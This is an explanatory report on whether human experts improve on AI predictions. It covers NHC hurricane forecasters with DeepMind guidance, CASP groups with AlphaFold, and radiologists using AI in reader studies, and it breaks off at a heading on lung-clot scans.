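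Later that morning the NHC moved its track east, but EconoTimes reports that it still lay west of the DeepMind and HCCA tracks. The forecasters allowed for a more easterly track when deciding whom to warn. The hurricane watch in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 4* (2026) stretched from Bay St. Louis, Mississippi, to Indian Pass, Florida, which included Destin. People there were first warned more than two days ahead, even though the official track pointed elsewhere.

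By early on 8 October, forecaster Philippe Papin was relying more on DeepMind and HCCA, which he called "our best performing track guidance this year" in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026). His forecast positions imply a landfall near the Alabama-Florida border, roughly 100 km west of Destin and within about an hour of the actual time. That distance is close to the NHC's average error in 2025 for a forecast nearly two days ahead.

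*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports an analysis by HurriLab, a weather technology company. Three days ahead, the DeepMind ensembles predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the right place. The European and American physics ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, led the introduction of AI models at the NHC and is another co-author of DeepMind's paper. The analysis covers only models, so it does not measure how much accuracy the official forecast lost.

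In this storm, giving weight to the physics models moved the official track away from the better forecast. The hedge was still reasonable on 7 October. The DeepMind model had the best average record, but even the best model on average is often wrong about a particular storm, and several established models disagreed with it. As with the New York blizzard, a single storm can't show whether forecasters hedge too much.

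The forecasters again did better on intensity. NHC director Michael Brennan said that the centre's blended forecast predicted the strength of Isaias better than DeepMind did, but he gave no figures (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, NPR). On 8 October, Papin forecast that winds would peak at 110 mph and ease to 105 mph by Friday afternoon. Isaias peaked at 120 mph and came ashore at 105 mph. Papin noted that his prediction for the first day was close to DeepMind's and HCCA's, so the centre's advantage may have come from other forecasts or later hours.

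### Accuracy traded for steadier forecasts

Forecasters have a reason to depart from the best model even when doing so makes their forecasts less accurate. A model's predicted track can shift from one stretch of coast in the morning to another in the evening, and then back again. Officials deciding whether to evacuate an area can't easily act on forecasts like that. NHC forecasters therefore tend to move the track gradually and wait to see whether a shift in the models persists. According to Local 10, the NHC knows that it will lose some accuracy this way.

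Cangialosi and colleagues measured how much Atlantic forecasts for four and five days ahead changed from one cycle to the next in 2023–25. The forecasters' official track changed less than the tracks from the American, European and British physics models and two leading consensus products. It was about as accurate as one of those products, a plain consensus called TVCA. The comparison did not include the DeepMind model.

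Hurricane Lowell passed close to the westernmost islands of Hawaii in September 2026. Over the three days before its closest approach, its expected path shifted well to the east. The DeepMind model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast over the whole storm, but its early predictions jumped around while the NHC's moved steadily east. In Franklin's view, the official forecast settled on the right track near Hawaii sooner and was more consistent about the timing, both of which matter to people in the storm's path.

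Whether moving the official track gradually reduces accuracy depends on whether jumps in the guidance usually persist. Suppose the latest guidance moves 60 miles east. If such jumps usually reverse by two thirds, a forecaster who moves the track 20 miles has made the best estimate. If they usually persist, the forecaster expects to move it another 40 miles later, and until then the official track is on average 40 miles too far west. Anyone who sees the guidance can then predict the direction of the official error. In that case the official forecast, rather than the guidance, is inefficient, because the forecaster has put steadiness ahead of the best estimate.

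Neither the NHC's report nor Franklin's figures separate the accuracy forecasters deliberately give up to keep their track steady from the accuracy they lose through misjudgment, so it is unclear how much of DeepMind's lead comes from that choice. Software could also steady the model's track, for example by averaging its last few runs. If the smoothed track were steadier and more accurate than the official one, caution would be a weak argument for the forecasters' edits.

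### Storms that strengthen quickly

The best evidence for the forecasters comes from rapid intensification, when a storm's maximum winds rise by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. People on the coast can go to bed expecting a minor hurricane and be hit by a catastrophic one. The NHC scores these predictions with the critical success index, calculated like the threat score for heavy rain. If forecasters predict ten episodes, of which six happen, and miss four others, they score 6/14, or 0.43.

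In both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts for 2023–25 scored higher than the guidance available at the time and detected a larger share of rapid intensification episodes. When rapid intensification was happening or forecast in the Atlantic, their wind errors were also smaller than the models' at nearly every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, their errors were among the smallest only up to 36 hours ahead, and some consensus products and regional models did better after that.

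Most of that period came before the NHC used AI. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) includes the DeepMind model in its preliminary Atlantic results for 2025 alone. The official forecast detected more episodes and scored higher than any model, while DeepMind did about as well as an older physics-based hurricane model. The sample is small, with 23 Atlantic episodes that year, but better forecasts are most valuable for these storms.

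Part of the forecasters' advantage may come from the NHC's use of an average of the model's 50 predictions. If ten predictions show a storm strengthening very rapidly and the other 40 do not, the average will show only moderate strengthening. A forecaster can look at the individual predictions and decide that the ten are right. Forecasters also have measurements from aircraft inside the storm. In Isaias, radar on one aircraft showed that the storm was becoming more upright despite strong winds aloft, and Papin cited its improving structure when he predicted further strengthening. The software that updates older model runs adjusts only the storm's position and strength, so it leaves out such details.

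Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was the forecasters' clearest success. Almost three days beforehand, when Melissa was still in Category 1, they predicted that it would make landfall as a Category 5 hurricane, the highest category. The NHC had never before predicted Category 5 for a storm that was still so weak. Its intensity forecasts for Melissa were more accurate than every model's at nearly every range. Google DeepMind credits its model with helping the NHC predict the storm's rapid strengthening. In their preview, Cangialosi and colleagues agree that AI ensembles, along with better regional models, gave forecasters the confidence to predict more extreme winds. The AI model therefore probably helped the NHC make forecasts that were more accurate than the model's own.

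## Protein structure prediction by expert groups and by AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, or sequence, quickly and cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take months. Since 1994, researchers have competed every two years to predict shapes from sequences in a blind contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Most of the leading entries now use AlphaFold, a series of AI systems from Google DeepMind. Experts in this field mostly choose what to feed into AlphaFold, run it many times and pick among the results, whereas weather forecasters mostly edit a model's output.

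The latest round, CASP17, ended with a conference in Rome in late November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, published by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first on single proteins, complexes of several proteins, and immune complexes, such as an antibody bound to its target. Its system, EnsembleFold, collects extra evolutionary data, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best candidate. The report relies on the supercomputing centre's account and gives neither scores nor a comparison with AlphaFold alone, so readers can't tell how much the team's work added. The assessors of the previous round, CASP16 in 2024, have published detailed results, which suggest a "performance plateau", according to CASP (2026).

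### How CASP tests and scores predictions

Laboratories that are about to solve a protein's structure by experiment let CASP release the protein's sequence. Participants submit up to five ranked predictions before the structure becomes public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structure. Servers must submit predictions automatically, typically within about three days. Expert groups have longer and may intervene as they like, though they don't have to change anything by hand. CASP registered 195 expert groups and 74 servers for the 2026 round, and several laboratories enter both divisions.

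The main score for a single chain is the global distance test, or GDT. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula:

*GDT* = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Software first lays the predicted structure over the experimental one. *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that then lie within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their true positions, and *P*₂, *P*₄ and *P*₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If these are 70%, 90%, 96% and 100%, the score is their average, 89 out of 100.

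In a complex, the chains also have to meet at the right place. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes*, an assessment of the 2022 round, used a score called DockQ, which combines several older measures into one number from 0 to 1:

*DockQ* = [*F* + 1/(1 + (*i*/1.5)²) + 1/(1 + (*L*/8.5)²)] / 3

*F* is the share of real contacts between the chains that the prediction reproduces. The typical errors, in ångströms, are *i* for the region where the chains touch and *L* for the position of the smaller chain once the larger one is lined up. A prediction that reproduces 60% of the contacts, with errors of 1.5 and 8.5 ångströms, scores (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.53. Researchers usually treat a score of 0.23 as acceptable and 0.8 as high quality.

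### AlphaFold 2 and the attempts to refine its predictions

For much of CASP's history, methods with human input did better than automated servers, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' overview of CASP16. An expert could, for example, recognise a distantly related protein whose structure was already known, or reject a prediction that made no chemical sense.

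AlphaFold 2 changed this in 2020, at CASP14. Its main input is a multiple sequence alignment, a table that lines up the protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. If the amino acids at two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 had learned from known structures to predict a protein's shape from such patterns. The best predictions for single proteins that year had a median GDT above 90, and many matched the experimental structure to within experimental uncertainty.

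The same round included a fairly direct test of overrides. In the refinement category, the organisers gave groups a finished prediction and asked them to improve it. Simpkin and colleagues, who assessed the category, found that only four groups did better than if they had returned the starting structures unchanged. Some of the starting structures came from AlphaFold 2, and the groups could hardly improve those. Many of the apparent errors in them occurred where the protein touched a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, or where two of its own parts met. Most groups refined structures with physics simulations and other software, so the result concerns experts' methods more than their judgment by eye. CASP dropped the category before the next round.

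### AlphaFold 3 with and without an expert's choices

By CASP16, predictions for single proteins had little room left to improve. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, found that the best prediction for every domain (a part of a protein that folds as a unit) had the right overall fold. In most categories the best groups were only slightly more accurate than AlphaFold alone, and for single proteins an automated server had the highest average score.

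CASP's *groups analysis* gives average GDT scores for laboratories that entered both divisions. Five of them are:

| Laboratory | Server | Expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | 87.61 | 87.56 |
| Zheng | 87.13 | 86.80 |
| Elofsson (server: AlphaFold 3) | 86.31 | 85.69 |
| Kihara | 83.60 | 86.00 |
| DeepFold | 81.70 | 82.26 |

(The averages cover 84 domains, or 83 for the AlphaFold 3 server.)

The two expert groups that beat their own servers had the two weakest servers, and neither group's average score reached that of AlphaFold 3 alone. However, the Kihara group ranked above AlphaFold 3 on CASP's measure, which compares each group with the rest of the field on every target. Comparing a laboratory's expert group with its server gives a rough estimate of the value of intervention, because the laboratory may run different software in the two divisions and its expert group has more time.

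*AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison of AlphaFold 3 with and without an expert's help. AlphaFold 3 had just come out at the time and was available only on a website. Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University submitted the website's five predictions for each target under the name AF3-server. He also entered predictions from additional runs under his own name, choosing them by AlphaFold's confidence scores and by inspecting the structures. The first entry approximates the AI alone, while in the second an expert could replace AlphaFold's top-ranked prediction with another of its predictions.

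Elofsson could not detect any improvement from the manual work. On single domains, AF3-server was slightly ahead when only the top-ranked predictions counted, because it happened to rank a better prediction first for two domains. The difference disappeared when he compared the best of the five predictions in each entry. On complexes, both entries averaged a DockQ of about 0.53, with no significant difference, although each made the better choice on a few targets. Small differences in accuracy can move a group many places in CASP's official ranking, which placed Elofsson's entry 21st and AF3-server 35th on hard complexes, but Elofsson's entry 16th and AF3-server 2nd on those of medium difficulty.

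The comparison covers only one expert, who selected predictions but did not reshape them. AF3-server was also not fully automatic, because the website did not accept complexes with more than 5,000 amino acids and other units. Elofsson had to decide where to cut the largest ones and then join the predicted pieces. The result is good evidence that choosing among AlphaFold 3's predictions by eye adds little for a typical target, but it doesn't cover every way an expert could intervene.

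An extra phase of CASP16 gave experts more scope to use outside knowledge, because the organisers withheld the stoichiometry, meaning how many copies of each chain a complex contains. Elofsson tried different numbers and kept those that AlphaFold 3 scored highest. This gave the right first answer for 14 of 41 targets, and his manual choices raised the count to 15. Yet Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that for about 70% of protein complexes, many groups identified the right numbers, usually from related complexes. The two figures cover different sets of targets, but they suggest that an expert who looks up related complexes has information that AlphaFold's confidence score doesn't capture.

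### Editing outputs and steering inputs

Experts can override AlphaFold by moving part of a predicted structure by hand. They can also change its inputs, run it more times, or select a different prediction from those it produces. The CASP16 assessors attribute most of the gains over standard AlphaFold to better inputs and more runs.

Inputs seem to have mattered most for single proteins. Yuan and colleagues found that groups that built their own alignments, often by searching more databases for relatives of the protein, were more accurate than groups that didn't, by a small but statistically significant margin. These groups may also be better in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the alignments. Some groups also gained by giving AlphaFold a well-chosen fragment instead of the full sequence. AlphaFold still made the prediction, so these experts were changing its input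 rather than overriding its output.

Running AlphaFold more times made the most difference for complexes. The top-ranked predictions from a basic version of AlphaFold 2 had an average DockQ of 0.46, compared with 0.53 for AlphaFold 3. The MassiveFold project ran AlphaFold 2 thousands of times with varied settings, and Elofsson found its predictions about as good as AlphaFold 3's. Some runs start the search in a different place or use a different part of the alignment, and a few of these may find the right arrangement when a standard run fails.

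More runs help only if someone can tell which prediction is best. CASP gave all participants the MassiveFold predictions, about 8,040 for most targets, and asked them to pick the most accurate. This extra phase helped some weaker groups but generally did not improve on the predictions that participants already had. For single proteins, the best independent selection method typically picked predictions that scored about 0.05 below the best available one, on a local accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Picks based on AlphaFold 2's own confidence scores were only about 0.02 below. Yuan and colleagues call ranking predictions a persistent weakness across most groups. Elofsson's manual selection is consistent with this, since he had more predictions to choose from and gained nothing measurable.

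Manual work on AlphaFold's output has sometimes helped. In 2022, participants' predictions for complexes beat the standard AlphaFold program's in more than a third of cases, partly because participants manually assembled large complexes from smaller parts that AlphaFold had predicted. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*, conclude that expert intervention can often produce better structures than the available software. However, assembling a complex from parts gets around a limit on what the program can handle, which is different from correcting a shape it has already predicted.

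Software can also guide the predictions in place of experts. The Yang laboratory's server focused mainly on alignments, and its average was as high as that of the laboratory's expert group. Its developers had built their expertise into the program, so nobody had to apply it again to each protein. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) goes further, using an AI agent to rearrange the alignments for a complex and repeat the prediction. In one success, the DockQ rose from 0.04 to 0.75. In another case, the agent found an arrangement that scored 0.79 but kept the default prediction, which scored 0.38. In a third, it replaced a prediction that scored 0.68 with one that scored 0.57. Like the human groups, the agent has difficulty recognising its best result.

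### Antibodies, drugs and RNA

Complexes remain much harder to predict than single proteins. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of the targets were highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Predictions were worst for antibodies bound to other proteins. When two proteins have interacted for millions of years, a change in one favours a matching change in the other, and these paired changes are visible in the sequence alignment. An antibody and the virus protein it binds have not evolved together in this way, so AlphaFold lacks its most useful evidence of where they touch.

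A group led by Dima Kozakov and Sandor Vajda did best on these, by a wide margin according to Boston University's *Vajda, Kozakov and colleagues part of CASP-winning team in protein multimers category*. They began with docking, an older technique that fits two known shapes together in many positions and uses physics to estimate which fits are plausible. They then ran several versions of AlphaFold extensively to explore and refine the candidates. They still scored poorly on three of the eight antibody targets.

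This is the clearest case in CASP16 of experts adding accuracy to AlphaFold, which they did by supplying starting points that AlphaFold was unlikely to find. Kryshtafovych and colleagues caution that it is unknown how much of the success came from the docking. Measuring this would require running AlphaFold just as many times without docking. In 2026, CASP made immune complexes a separate category and still described them as a major failure area for AI methods.

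AlphaFold 3 did better on drug-like molecules. The organisers ran it as a control on complexes of a protein with a small molecule, and it comfortably outperformed every participating group. Its median error was just over 1 ångström, though some predictions were badly wrong. But the groups were not overriding AlphaFold 3, because they couldn't run it on the test molecules. Its public website accepted only a few standard small molecules. Most of the test molecules also resembled others in complexes with known structures, which made the task easier than for a new kind of drug.

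For RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into shapes, AI methods were no better than traditional ones in 2024. The best group, Vfold, combined the two. On single RNA strands, it averaged 0.51 on a similarity score from 0 to 1, while AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.46. Almost all predictions were poor when no related structure was available to copy from. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that few RNA structures are known, which leaves AI systems little to learn from.

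### Errors that a structural biologist can foresee

Yuan and colleagues studied the single-protein targets that most groups found hard. Several of the errors reflected AlphaFold's frequent failure to predict a different shape for a shortened protein than for the whole one. One target was a piece of a virus protein that had been cut in the middle of a domain. Most predictions kept the end of the piece as a straight helix, as it probably is in the full protein, but in the experiment it had folded back and joined a flat sheet. A biologist who knows about this weakness could check where the sequence was cut and expect errors there. AlphaFold could produce the right shape, since four of the five predictions from one group that samples heavily came close to it.

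Other proteins change shape when they bind to a partner. In a complex that bacteria use for defence, most groups predicted the structured parts of one protein but got the direction of a loop wrong, probably because the loop settles into place only when it binds to its partner. AlphaFold also tends to make flexible or irregular stretches too regular. Predictions also tend to be worse for large proteins. Of the 21 single-protein targets whose best prediction scored below 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

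Some of AlphaFold's errors can be detected from its confidence scores. It estimates its accuracy for each amino acid, for the distance between any two parts, and for the contact between chains. In CASP16, the correlation between AlphaFold 3's contact score and the actual DockQ was 0.66. Of the 420 structures Elofsson generated for complexes of several RNA strands, 309 had strands lying on top of each other, which is physically impossible. Anyone could see this, but AlphaFold 3 had also marked these structures as clashing and given them negative scores. Elofsson discarded them and ran the program again.

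Raw scores are hard to interpret because a contact score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts them into the probability that a prediction passes a chosen DockQ threshold. It uses isotonic regression, which estimates this probability from how often past predictions with similar scores passed, and requires that it never fall as the score rises. A biologist who merely suspects that a contact is wrong may have nothing to add to a calibrated probability. But one who can also tell which way a loop will move knows something that AlphaFold's prediction lacks, which would count against its efficiency relative to that biologist.

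Some of AlphaFold's apparent errors may instead reflect flaws or limits in the experimental structures. Predictions agree less well with poor-quality experimental structures. In one virus protein, many groups predicted a helix where the experiment showed a flexible loop, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that the protein may take both shapes. For three other CASP16 targets, an assessor compared the experimental and predicted structures with the raw microscope data and suggested possible corrections to the experimental ones.

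## Radiologists reading scans with AI suggestions

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, now often work with software that marks suspicious areas or estimates the probability of a disease. They often can't check a reading against an answer as firm as the experiments biologists use to check a predicted protein shape. In experiments on chest X-rays and prostate scans, the AI was more accurate than most radiologists, and radiologists who saw its output either improved little or stayed less accurate than the AI alone. On chest X-rays, the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it poorly with the AI's predictions.

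### How a reader study works

In a reader study, doctors interpret past scans with and without AI, and researchers score both sets of answers against a reference standard. In *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, twelve physicians read 230 chest X-rays twice, once with a commercial AI and once without. A four-week washout period between readings gave them time to forget the images. Their average AUC was 0.861 without the AI and 0.886 with it. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.867, but across all 6,006 patients in the study rather than on those 230 X-rays, so it is unclear whether the assisted physicians were more accurate than the AI.

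The effect of AI is harder to isolate when radiologists read different scans with and without it. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays without AI and then 50 different ones with it. Their average score rose from 597 to 619 and their reading time fell by about 40%. The AI may have caused both changes, but the second set may also have been easier, and the radiologists had practised on the first.

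The reference standard depends on the disease. A biopsy can show whether a patient has prostate cancer, but many findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test. Where one exists, doctors mostly order it for patients they already suspect of having the disease. Researchers therefore often use the combined opinion of several specialists as the standard.

Reading in a study also differs from reading in a hospital. No patient is waiting for the result, the reader can't phone the treating doctor, and the reader clicks or moves a slider instead of writing a report. Researchers often include a higher proportion of patients with disease than a clinic would see. These differences may make readers less careful, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of this. Its participants were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists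 who had first read the same X-rays, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Chest X-rays with and without AI and patient history

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. The researchers showed the radiologists X-rays alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

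A patient's medical history can change how a radiologist interprets an image. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is the likely cause if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if they haven't.

The experiment had three versions. In one, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays, 15 in each condition, and never saw a patient twice. In another, 33 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists each read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then again with it. The repeated readings showed how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient, while the version without repeats ruled out any effect of memory.

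Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York set the reference standard by reading every case with the patient's history. A condition counted as present if they gave it an average probability above 50%. Participants also gave probabilities, and the researchers measured how far each was from the standard, so a radiologist who gave 70% to a condition the panel judged present had an error of 0.3. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The average error for these findings was 0.22.

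The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their predictions and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average error did not fall significantly. Seeing patient history reduced their average error by 4%, a statistically significant change. These results held under several other reference standards, including one based on the other participants' answers.

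The researchers also calculated that an ideal combination of the AI's prediction and one radiologist's unassisted opinion, formed with the patient's history, would have an AUC of 0.88. The radiologists' opinions therefore contained information that the AI's predictions lacked, so the AI was not efficient relative to them. Some of this apparent information may be habits they share with the panel of radiologists who set the reference standard. But the benefit of patient history suggests that much of it is real.

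### Why better advice did not improve the readings

Radiologists moved towards the AI's more accurate predictions without becoming more accurate on average, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when they were close to zero, meaning that the AI was confident a condition was absent, and reduced it when they were in the uncertain middle range. They also improved accuracy for radiologists who had been unsure without AI, but reduced it for those who had already been confident that a condition was absent.

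More information can't make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for errors in how radiologists used it. They worked with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 10% is odds of 1/9. Their model of how a radiologist reaches a new opinion is equivalent to:

*new odds* = *F*ᵇ × *O*ᵈ

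*O* is the radiologist's own odds, and *F* is the factor by which the AI's prediction should change them. The exponent *b* is the weight the radiologist gives to the AI's evidence, and *d* is the weight they give to their own. An ideal radiologist has *b* = *d* = 1 and calculates *F* given what they have already seen in the image.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it, and the radiologist's own estimate is 50%. The AI's prediction raises the odds from 1/9 for an average patient to 3/7, a factor *F* of about 3.9. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, the radiologist should multiply their own odds of 1 by 3.9, which gives a probability of 79%.

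The radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than that. The best-fitting model had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. In the example, the new odds are 3.9 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.4, so the radiologist's estimate rises only from 50% to 59%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. It reduces the benefit of good advice, but it can't explain why the AI's predictions did harm, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer.

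The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. When a radiologist estimates a 50% chance of a condition and the AI estimates 30%, the radiologist has probably seen a suspicious shadow. If the shadow were disease, the AI would usually have given a high probability too. Its 30% is high for an average patient but low for one with such a shadow. The radiologist should therefore lower the estimate, perhaps to 40%, but instead raises it to 59%. The researchers call this error signal dependence neglect.

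They then sorted the readings by how a radiologist who ignored this overlap would respond to the AI's prediction:

| Expected response | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change with ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The large gain in the first row and the smaller losses in the other two almost cancel out. The pattern fits the explanation well, and models without signal dependence neglect could not reproduce the losses. But the researchers only inferred these errors from the radiologists' answers, so the radiologists may have reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI works.

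### Assigning each X-ray to a radiologist or to the AI

Agarwal and colleagues next calculated who should read each X-ray: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The choice depended on the AI's prediction, the cost of mistakes and a fee of about $10 for each human reading.

Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions were rarely the best choice for reading a scan. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its predictions made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still and cost nothing. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than it was, but seeing its prediction made them less accurate. It was therefore usually better to leave the confident cases to the AI and have radiologists read the uncertain ones without seeing its prediction.

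For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI would read almost every X-ray if a missed case cost less than $100. If a missed case were extremely costly, radiologists would read up to 51% of the X-rays, most of them without AI. Dividing the X-rays this way could reduce both errors and costs compared with having radiologists read them all. If radiologists made ideal use of the AI's predictions, they would work with it on far more cases, so the recommendation depends on their mistakes in using it being hard to correct. The participants had only a short introduction to the AI and 50 examples of its output, and longer training might help.

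The calculation also treats each finding separately, although radiologists can have to check one X-ray for several findings. And they might read cases differently if they knew they were getting only the ones that were difficult for the AI.

### Which radiologists benefit

About 48% of the radiologists in the experiment became more accurate with AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues tried to find out which ones in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024). They analysed 140 of the participants on 15 findings and measured errors on a scale from 0 to 100. With AI, radiologists' average errors changed by anything from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point decrease. Their average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the effect was substantial for some. Part of the variation in the effect is chance, but after correcting for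 this, errors still fell by about 0.5 points on average for the half who benefited more and rose by about 0.4 for the other half.

Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and past use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Less accurate radiologists did not consistently gain more either. Yu and colleagues found a strong but false link between low skill and benefit when they measured both on the same scans, and it disappeared when they used different scans for each. The false link arises because a radiologist who happens to misread a few scans without AI looks unskilled, then appears to improve with AI because the bad luck doesn't repeat.

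The accuracy of the AI's advice mattered more. Advice within 20 points of the panel's probability reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average, while advice more than 80 points off increased them by about 17. AI errors this large were rare, but a human check should catch them, and the radiologists often let them influence their answers.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) returned to the question with data from all 227 radiologists. Their yes-or-no answers on the 15 findings agreed with the panel 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it. Martin also measured how well each radiologist's confidence matched their accuracy. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those with better-matched confidence gained more from AI, which makes sense because a reader has to know when to doubt their own opinion to use advice well. Among those with equally well-matched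 confidence, the less accurate gained more. Both analyses use the data from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, so they add detail about its participants but don't independently confirm its results.

### Overrides on prostate scans

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures overrides most directly. Eight radiologists looked for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans, and biopsies provided the reference standard. In the first round, each radiologist diagnosed 75 patients, giving one answer before seeing the AI's and a final one after. At least a month later, they saw their own accuracy and the AI's, then read 100 scans, half of them new, with the AI's answer visible from the start.

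| Accuracy | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 63.2% | not measured |
| Assisted radiologists | 66.2% | 69.6% |
| AI alone | 69.3% | 76.0% |

The AI improved the radiologists' accuracy in the first round, but in both rounds they would have been more accurate had they always followed it. The gap between the assisted radiologists and the AI was statistically significant only in the second round. When the AI disagreed with a radiologist's first diagnosis, the radiologist switched only 20% of the time. Giving the radiologists feedback on their accuracy did not measurably improve it. On the 50 patients who appeared in both rounds, assisted accuracy was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it, while the AI's accuracy was 70.0%.

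The counts that Chen and colleagues give for the second round show which overrides did the damage:

| Override | Total | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "no cancer" to "cancer" | 101 | 15 | 86 |
| From "cancer" to "no cancer" | 72 | 46 | 26 |
| All | 173 | 61 | 112 |

The radiologists were somewhat able to spot the AI's mistakes in both directions. The AI was wrong on 42% of its cancer calls overall, but on 64% of those the radiologists rejected. It was wrong on 8% of its all-clears overall, and on 15% of those they rejected. Overrides raise accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, so rejecting cancer calls improved accuracy while rejecting all-clears reduced it. The pattern was the same in the first round, where the radiologists were right in 48 of the 68 cases where they rejected a cancer call, but in only 16 of the 79 where they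 rejected an all-clear.

If radiologists had been allowed to override the AI only when it called cancer, accuracy in the second round would have risen from the AI's 76.0% to 78.5%. But sensitivity would have fallen from 87.5% to about 77%, and few doctors would accept missing that many more cancers. The radiologists' actual overrides lowered specificity from 70.6% to 63.2%. Sensitivity also fell, from 87.5% to 83.2%, although that drop was not statistically significant. Fear of missing a cancer could therefore justify adding cancer calls that are mostly wrong, but not the overrides as a whole.

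A majority vote among the eight assisted radiologists was right on 73.3% of patients in the first round, compared with 69.3% for the AI, a difference of only three patients. In the second round, the vote was slightly less accurate than the AI. The study is small and its AI was mediocre, with an AUC of 0.73 in the first round and 0.79 in the second. The radiologists had reason to distrust the AI, but they made more errors than it did.

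### Newer reader studies

Studies from 2026 extend the comparison to other tasks, though most emphasize the gain over unassisted doctors. In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), the AI alone had a sensitivity of 84.6%, significantly higher than that of eight radiologists, who then reread all the cases with its help. Trials of AI in mammogram screening for breast cancer provide much stronger evidence because they follow real patients.

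*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) tested 81 orthopaedic doctors on tasks from diagnosis to treatment, using the records of 307 patients. The AI alone scored 80.0%, while the most expert group of doctors scored 65.4% without it. Junior doctors with AI outscored the unassisted experts by 7.3%, which would still leave them below the AI alone. The result applies more to managing whole cases than to reading scans.

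Doctors can also edit outlines drawn by AI when they mark the tumour and nearby organs on a scan before radiotherapy for chest tumours. In *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026), all 17 cancer doctors drew faster with AI, and their outlines matched a panel's more closely. The most experienced doctors left the AI's version unchanged 65.7% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore came from the AI, whose unedited outlines already overlapped with the panel's by 92% on average.

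### Lung-clot scans in a hospital system

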